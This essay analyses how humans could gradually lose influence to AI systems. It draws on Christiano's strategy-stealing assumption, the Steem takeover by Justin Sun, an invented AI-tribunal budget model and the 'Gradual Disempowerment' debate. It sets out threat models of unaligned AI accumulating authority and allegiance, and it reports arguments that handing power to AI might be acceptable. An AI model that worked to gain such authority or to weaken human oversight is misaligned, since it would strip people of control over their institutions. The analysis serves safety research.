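In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a condition under which humans competing with an unaligned AI would keep influence in proportion to their resources. An unaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. Christiano assumed that whatever strategy such an AI used to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence.

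The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, no method guarantees the second player a win. If one did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method, since an extra mark never hurts the player who makes it. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Suppose humans control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could copy the AI's strategy. There would then be 100 equal players. If total influence is fixed and the rules favour nobody, each player can expect a hundredth of it, so the humans can expect to keep about 99%. They might do better by cooperating, for instance to shut the AI down.

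The total isn't always fixed, since a player can sometimes gain by threatening to destroy things that others value. People also have to be able to copy the AI, and in the discussion below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to do so. Christiano explained that he had meant the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument. He added that he was particularly worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Anyone tracking the human share of resources could then see it fall, whereas a shift in allegiance might leave that share unchanged.

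### Why authority is harder to copy

If an AI gets rich by building solar farms, people with money can build solar farms too. They would find it harder to copy an AI that gained influence by becoming the judge everybody obeys, because a boundary dispute needs one final ruling and so only one party can be the final court.

Money also buys only part of what gives a court authority. A government can pay for more judges and shorter queues, and these may win the court some goodwill. But the government can't pay people to believe that the court has a right to bind them. Someone who takes a bribe to praise a court is no more likely to accept its ruling against her.

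A defender of Christiano's assumption could answer that allegiance is just another resource, and that we should count it along with money and computers. Counting it makes the assumption easier to defend but less reassuring, because owning 99% of the world's wealth would no longer be enough to show that humans would keep 99% of the influence. Somebody would have to measure allegiance as well.

Human institutions start with an advantage, because parliaments and courts already have authority while a newly built AI system has none. If authority is hard to buy, that helps protect them from an AI that is merely rich, but not from one that people like better.

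### How Steem's new owner lost many of its users

A fight over a social network in 2020 shows how this protection can work. Steem is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It supports a site called Steemit, where users earn tokens for popular posts. Token holders elect 20 "block producers", who run the ledger and can change its rules if 17 of them agree. Each holder's votes are weighted by the tokens they hold, and each can vote for up to 30 candidates, so the holders of the largest bloc of tokens can fill every seat.

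In early 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company behind Steemit. The company held about 20% of all Steem tokens and had promised not to vote with them. The block producers didn't trust Sun to keep that promise, so they changed the software to stop these tokens from voting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, used the ledger's records to reconstruct what followed. On 2 March new block producers took all 20 seats within an hour and lifted the restriction.

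Sun's 20% would not have been enough for this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Crypto Logic* explains that he persuaded several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote with the millions of tokens they held. He now controlled the network under its own rules, and the old block producers could not win it back. On 20 March they and their supporters launched a copy called Hive, which kept all token balances except Sun's and the others used in the takeover.

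Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, concludes in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021) that the company had never really owned its tokens, because the community stopped it from using them in a way they disliked. Buterin defines legitimacy as a pattern in which people go along with an outcome because they expect everyone else to. This does not require them to believe that an institution has a right to rule. For example, a user could move to Hive only because her readers were moving, with no view about who deserved to run the network.

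The users' victory was also incomplete. Many long-standing users left, but Sun's supporters, many of them in South Korea, stayed. Li and colleagues found that after the takeover, voting power was less concentrated on Hive than on Steem, but more concentrated than it had been on Steem before the takeover. Loyalty was also related to money. In *Web3 Social Platforms*, Ba, Galdeman and colleagues found that financial links, such as transfers and loans of tokens, were as important as social ones for predicting which users would move to Hive.

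Buterin doesn't think community feeling can stop users from switching to a rival's much better product, however many people tell them not to. He points out that traders kept using Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, through many scandals. An AI-run institution could therefore attract many people just by being much better, even if many others objected.

Humans who owned 99% of everything could then be in Sun's position, controlling the official institutions but not the people who used to rely on them. The comparison has limits, because Hive's founders could copy a ledger in a few weeks at little cost, while nobody can copy a country's land, prisons or police. A government that loses people's allegiance therefore keeps far more power over them than Sun had.

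### From better results to lost influence

The argument that human institutions could lose influence in this way has six steps:

1. AI-run institutions make some decisions better than human ones do.
2. People notice the difference.
3. People who use AI-run institutions come to feel allegiance to them.
4. That allegiance lets AI-run institutions make binding decisions.
5. Human institutions lose practice and public support.
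6. The change is hard to reverse.

If all six happen, humans lose influence even if they own as much as before. The evidence for the steps is very uneven.

AI already makes some narrow decisions better than people. Waymo's injury record is the best-documented example, though no AI-run court or ministry has a comparable public record. AI is improving so quickly that counting on human institutions to stay ahead would be unwise.

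People are likely to notice better decisions where cases are frequent and feedback is quick, as with benefit claims, and much less likely to notice them in areas such as flood defence. They may also be slow to give an AI system credit, like the Germans who thought less of a budget when they read that an AI had made it. But anyone can tell that a tribunal is cheap and decides cases the same day, so speed and price could attract users even if the rulings were no better.

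The move from use to allegiance has the least support. In the Punjab experiment, good news about state courts raised villagers' trust in them, but nobody had to accept an unwelcome ruling. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who trusted AI may have been the first to use it. The association offers an AI arbitrator, so it has an interest in the result.

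*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect users to start deferring to an AI system. It argues that a system that can only give advice gradually becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's answers affect how fast this happens. A safety check on the first day could therefore find that no single answer can do much harm, and that finding could be wrong a year later. But such deference is not allegiance. A shopkeeper who never checks her chatbot's legal advice may check very carefully when a tribunal running on the same model orders her to pay a fine.

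Even widespread allegiance would not make a tribunal's decisions legally binding. A losing party can safely refuse to pay unless bailiffs will enforce the ruling, and bailiffs answer to the state. Human courts have so far kept control of this step. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel decision in Canada that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, India's Supreme Court put forward draft regulations on AI in June 2026, going further than the scattered guidance most judiciaries have issued. However, the Law360 article raises the question of how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the award contained no obvious blunders.

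AI-run institutions could also gain binding power over people who feel no allegiance to them. A parliament might send all small claims to an AI tribunal to save money, or a bank might put an AI arbitration clause in every customer's contract. So even if using these institutions doesn't create allegiance, people could still lose influence to them. That loss would be somewhat easier to reverse, because an institution that people merely tolerate has fewer defenders when a new government wants to close it.

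Sahoo describes a sequence in which institutions start to see human deliberation as an expensive delay, delegate more to AI to avoid it, and let people's skills fade from lack of practice until they can no longer contest the decisions. Each step is plausible, and there is a similar worry about airline pilots who rarely fly by hand, but Sahoo argues for the sequence without measuring it. Loss of public support seems less certain than loss of practice. In Punjab, the rival institution lost only about 5% of villagers' contributions, and in Medellín, neither the state nor the gangs reliably gained at the other's expense.

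Whether people could reverse the change would depend on what they had kept. Steem's users set up an alternative in only 18 days, but they had a complete copy of everything they needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. It adds that many transfers of decisions to AI could each be reasonable yet together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Such a loss would be easier to undo if delegations expired unless legislators renewed them.

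Events could also interrupt the process long before it became permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or a series of terrible rulings could stop people from switching allegiance or lead them to switch back. An institution whose support depends on its results would be especially vulnerable to such rulings.

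A long chain of reasoning can also lead to an unlikely conclusion even when every step sounds likely. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six happening would be only about 26%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a partial shift could still matter.

### AI tribunals with a twentieth of the budget

An invented example shows how far influence could shift while resource shares stay the same. Suppose a country lets anyone with a dispute choose between a human court and an AI-run tribunal. The tribunals get 5% of the justice budget every year and at first decide 10% of disputes. Each year a fifth of the people still using human courts switch to the tribunals, and nobody switches back.

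After *n* years, the human courts decide a share of 0.9 × 0.8^*n*. The table also shows how cheap an AI case must be relative to a human one if both sides spend their whole budget. The last column assumes that 40% of people always stay with the human courts, so only the other 50% who started there can leave.

| Year | Decided by AI | Cost of an AI case compared with a human one | Decided by AI if 40% never switch |
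|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1/2 | 10% |
| 1 | 28% | 1/7 | 20% |
| 2 | 42% | 1/14 | 28% |
| 3 | 54% | 1/22 | 34% |
| 4 | 63% | 1/33 | 40% |
| 5 | 70% | 1/45 | 44% |

After five years the tribunals decide about 70% of disputes with 5% of the money, so each AI case must cost about one forty-fifth as much as a human one. Part of that gap arises because the human courts still spend 95% of the budget but hear only a third as many cases as before, which triples their cost per case. The tribunals only have to cut their own cost per case to about a seventh of what it was. That may well be possible with software, because an extra case costs little more than the computing time, but it would be harder to cut costs that far for hearings with witnesses or site visits.

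Cost can also limit the shift. If an AI case always cost at least a tenth as much as a human one, 5% of the budget would pay for only about a third of all disputes, however many people wanted to use the tribunals. The rest would have to wait or go back to the human courts. People who refuse to switch would also limit it. If 40% refused, the AI share would never exceed 60% and would not pass half until the eighth year.

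The tribunals could decide 70% of disputes and still have less than 70% of the influence over justice, because parliament writes the law and one supreme court ruling can matter more than 10,000 rulings on parking fines. If human judges hear every appeal, the tribunals may have very little flexible influence. They would have much more if they could choose between readings of a vague law and their choices became precedents, or if legislators started asking them to draft the next law.

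The example also leaves open why people switched. If they switched only because the tribunals were cheap, a price rise or a bad year could send them back to human courts. They would show allegiance by obeying rulings against them that they could easily ignore, or by staying with the tribunals after human courts became just as cheap.

The fixed budget is probably the least realistic part. A finance minister who saw human courts spending 95% of the money on 30% of the disputes would want to move some of it. Resources would then shift a few years after influence did, so anyone watching only the budget would notice the shift in influence late.

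### When the state no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) is the best-known account of how humans could gradually lose influence. It argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing power or plotting with others to do so. It would be enough for AI to become a more competitive alternative to people in nearly everything they do, from work and decision-making to art and companionship. This account doesn't depend on people feeling allegiance to AI.

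Their account of the state starts from governments' need for people. Citizens pay taxes on their wages, fight in wars and staff the offices that carry out policy. A government that treats them badly enough risks losing this support, so it has reason to listen to them. Once AI does most of the work, a government can get its money from AI companies and its administration from AI systems. It then loses much less if citizens withdraw their cooperation.

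Politicians may also rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Humans would still be sovereign in name, but officials might come to see human decision-making as slow or as a security risk. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect the economy, culture and the state to affect one another. For example, if AI-made films and news encouraged people to hand over more decisions to AI, voters might not object when the government did the same.

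Allegiance is also worth less to a government that has other sources of money and force, because it has less need for citizens who willingly pay taxes and obey. Citizens could stay fully loyal to their elected parliament and never come to trust AI, yet no longer get much in return for their loyalty.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares this future to rentier states, countries that get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than their people's work. It claims that most citizens of three such states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and free healthcare. Those two countries better illustrate a different worry, because their rulers provide generously for citizens but give them little say. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably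 because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests countries should settle who controls income from AI before it becomes large.

Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose wages as well as influence, so resource shares also change in their scenario. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, questions the economic prediction. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, humans can tax them. But even people who own all the capital depend on a state to enforce their property rights, so their share of wealth may be less secure than it looks if the state doesn't need them.

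The same response accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if AI systems are aligned, these people can ask them for honest advice about where events are heading. They have a strong incentive to keep their power, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The response guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

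That distinction matters for how we measure human influence. If 50 people controlled every AI-run institution, humans as a group might have lost no influence even though nearly every individual had lost almost all of theirs. The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't help here, since it only compares humans with AI and doesn't address which humans benefit.

### Adopting the same AI

The most obvious way to resist is to copy the AI-run institution. In the tribunal example, the human courts have 19 times as much money as the tribunals, so they could buy the same software, match the tribunals' speed and price, and keep human judges for anyone who wants them. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's strategy, and it would probably stop many people from leaving.

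Copying the tribunals works less well if the court can match them only by letting the software decide. A human judge who reads every file can't answer the same day. If she signs whatever the system recommends, the court keeps its users by becoming an AI-run institution itself. The state still owns the court's system and can change its instructions, which it could not do with a private tribunal. Copying can therefore preserve legal control even where it doesn't preserve human judgement, though the value of that control depends on whether anyone uses it.

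*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If such teams are more efficient, they could drive out people who work without AI, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. A court that adopted AI to keep up might change its idea of a good judgment without anyone having chosen to change it.

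### Forbidding what people can't copy

A majority that can ban a strategy doesn't have to copy it. Parliament could forbid AI tribunals to issue binding rulings, or tell bailiffs not to enforce their rulings. This seriously weakens the argument that humans would lose influence while keeping their resources, because the side with 99% of the resources usually also writes the rules.

But a ban needs political support, and the AI tribunals' users are also voters. In the example, the tribunals decide most disputes from the third year on, so a government that waited until then might have to take away something most people had come to depend on. Still, people can use a tribunal without being committed to defending it. Many drivers vote for lower speed limits, and people who liked the AI tribunals might still want a law that kept criminal trials for human judges. The ban would be hardest to pass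 if use had turned into allegiance, but that step has the least evidence behind it.

A country that bans AI-run agencies could also lose businesses to a neighbour whose agencies become much cheaper and better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about such competition, because only a few countries lead in AI and they will deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its promises. It also suggests dealing with gradual problems as they appear, since people will understand them better by then. That is reasonable for a tribunal that a government can close next year, but not for anything that gets harder to close the longer it runs.

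### An AI that hands authority back

An aligned AI might refuse authority that people would be unwise to give it, or return that authority when asked. AI developers have started to write such aims down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out the values the company intends them to have. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the document requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

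A rule like this is easiest to apply to a single dramatic act, such as helping someone seize a government. In the tribunal example, each person brings one dispute and gets a good ruling, and no single ruling disempowers anybody. An AI system that considered the total effect might have to turn away someone with a genuine problem because too many others had already come. That person would have some reason to resent being turned away, especially if the human court had a two-year queue.

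Handing authority back also requires somebody who can take it. If the human judges had retired, an AI tribunal that shut itself down would leave people with no court. A better-designed system might warn parliament early, publish its share of decisions each year and help to train human judges while enough of them remained to teach. Whether it did so would depend on whom its developers had aligned it to. A system aligned to the company that ran the tribunals would have little reason to train human judges who could compete with the company.

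### If people are happy with the change

Finally, giving up influence may not be a loss if people would still approve after thinking it over carefully. In an online reply to Kulveit, Matthew Barnett argued that someone who weighed all interests impartially might welcome a slow, non-violent loss of human power. His main precedent was the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change most people don't regret. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more narrowly that because people are often selfish and incompetent, refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It adds that the handover might even increase people's effective control over what happens to them.

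The aristocrats lost power to other people, who had been shut out and had as much right to a say as they did. Whether AI systems have a similar claim is a separate question, and the case for handing over decisions doesn't depend on the answer, as long as the decisions serve people better. A town that lets an AI system control its traffic lights has used its influence to get better traffic, and if it can take back control, it has given up very little.

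It is different if the town can't take back what it handed over. Flexible influence is valuable because people can't foresee what they will want, and an irrevocable handover ends that flexibility even if everyone is pleased with it. Future residents would also have to live with a choice nobody could have asked them about.

Approval can also be misleading. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that people who depend on an institution have a motive to think well of it. If so, people who could no longer do without an AI tribunal would tend to approve of it whether or not it deserved approval, especially if the same AI system had advised them in forming their opinions. Their approval would be better evidence that the tribunal deserved it if they gave it while human courts were still a workable alternative, and if those who approved included people who had recently lost a case.
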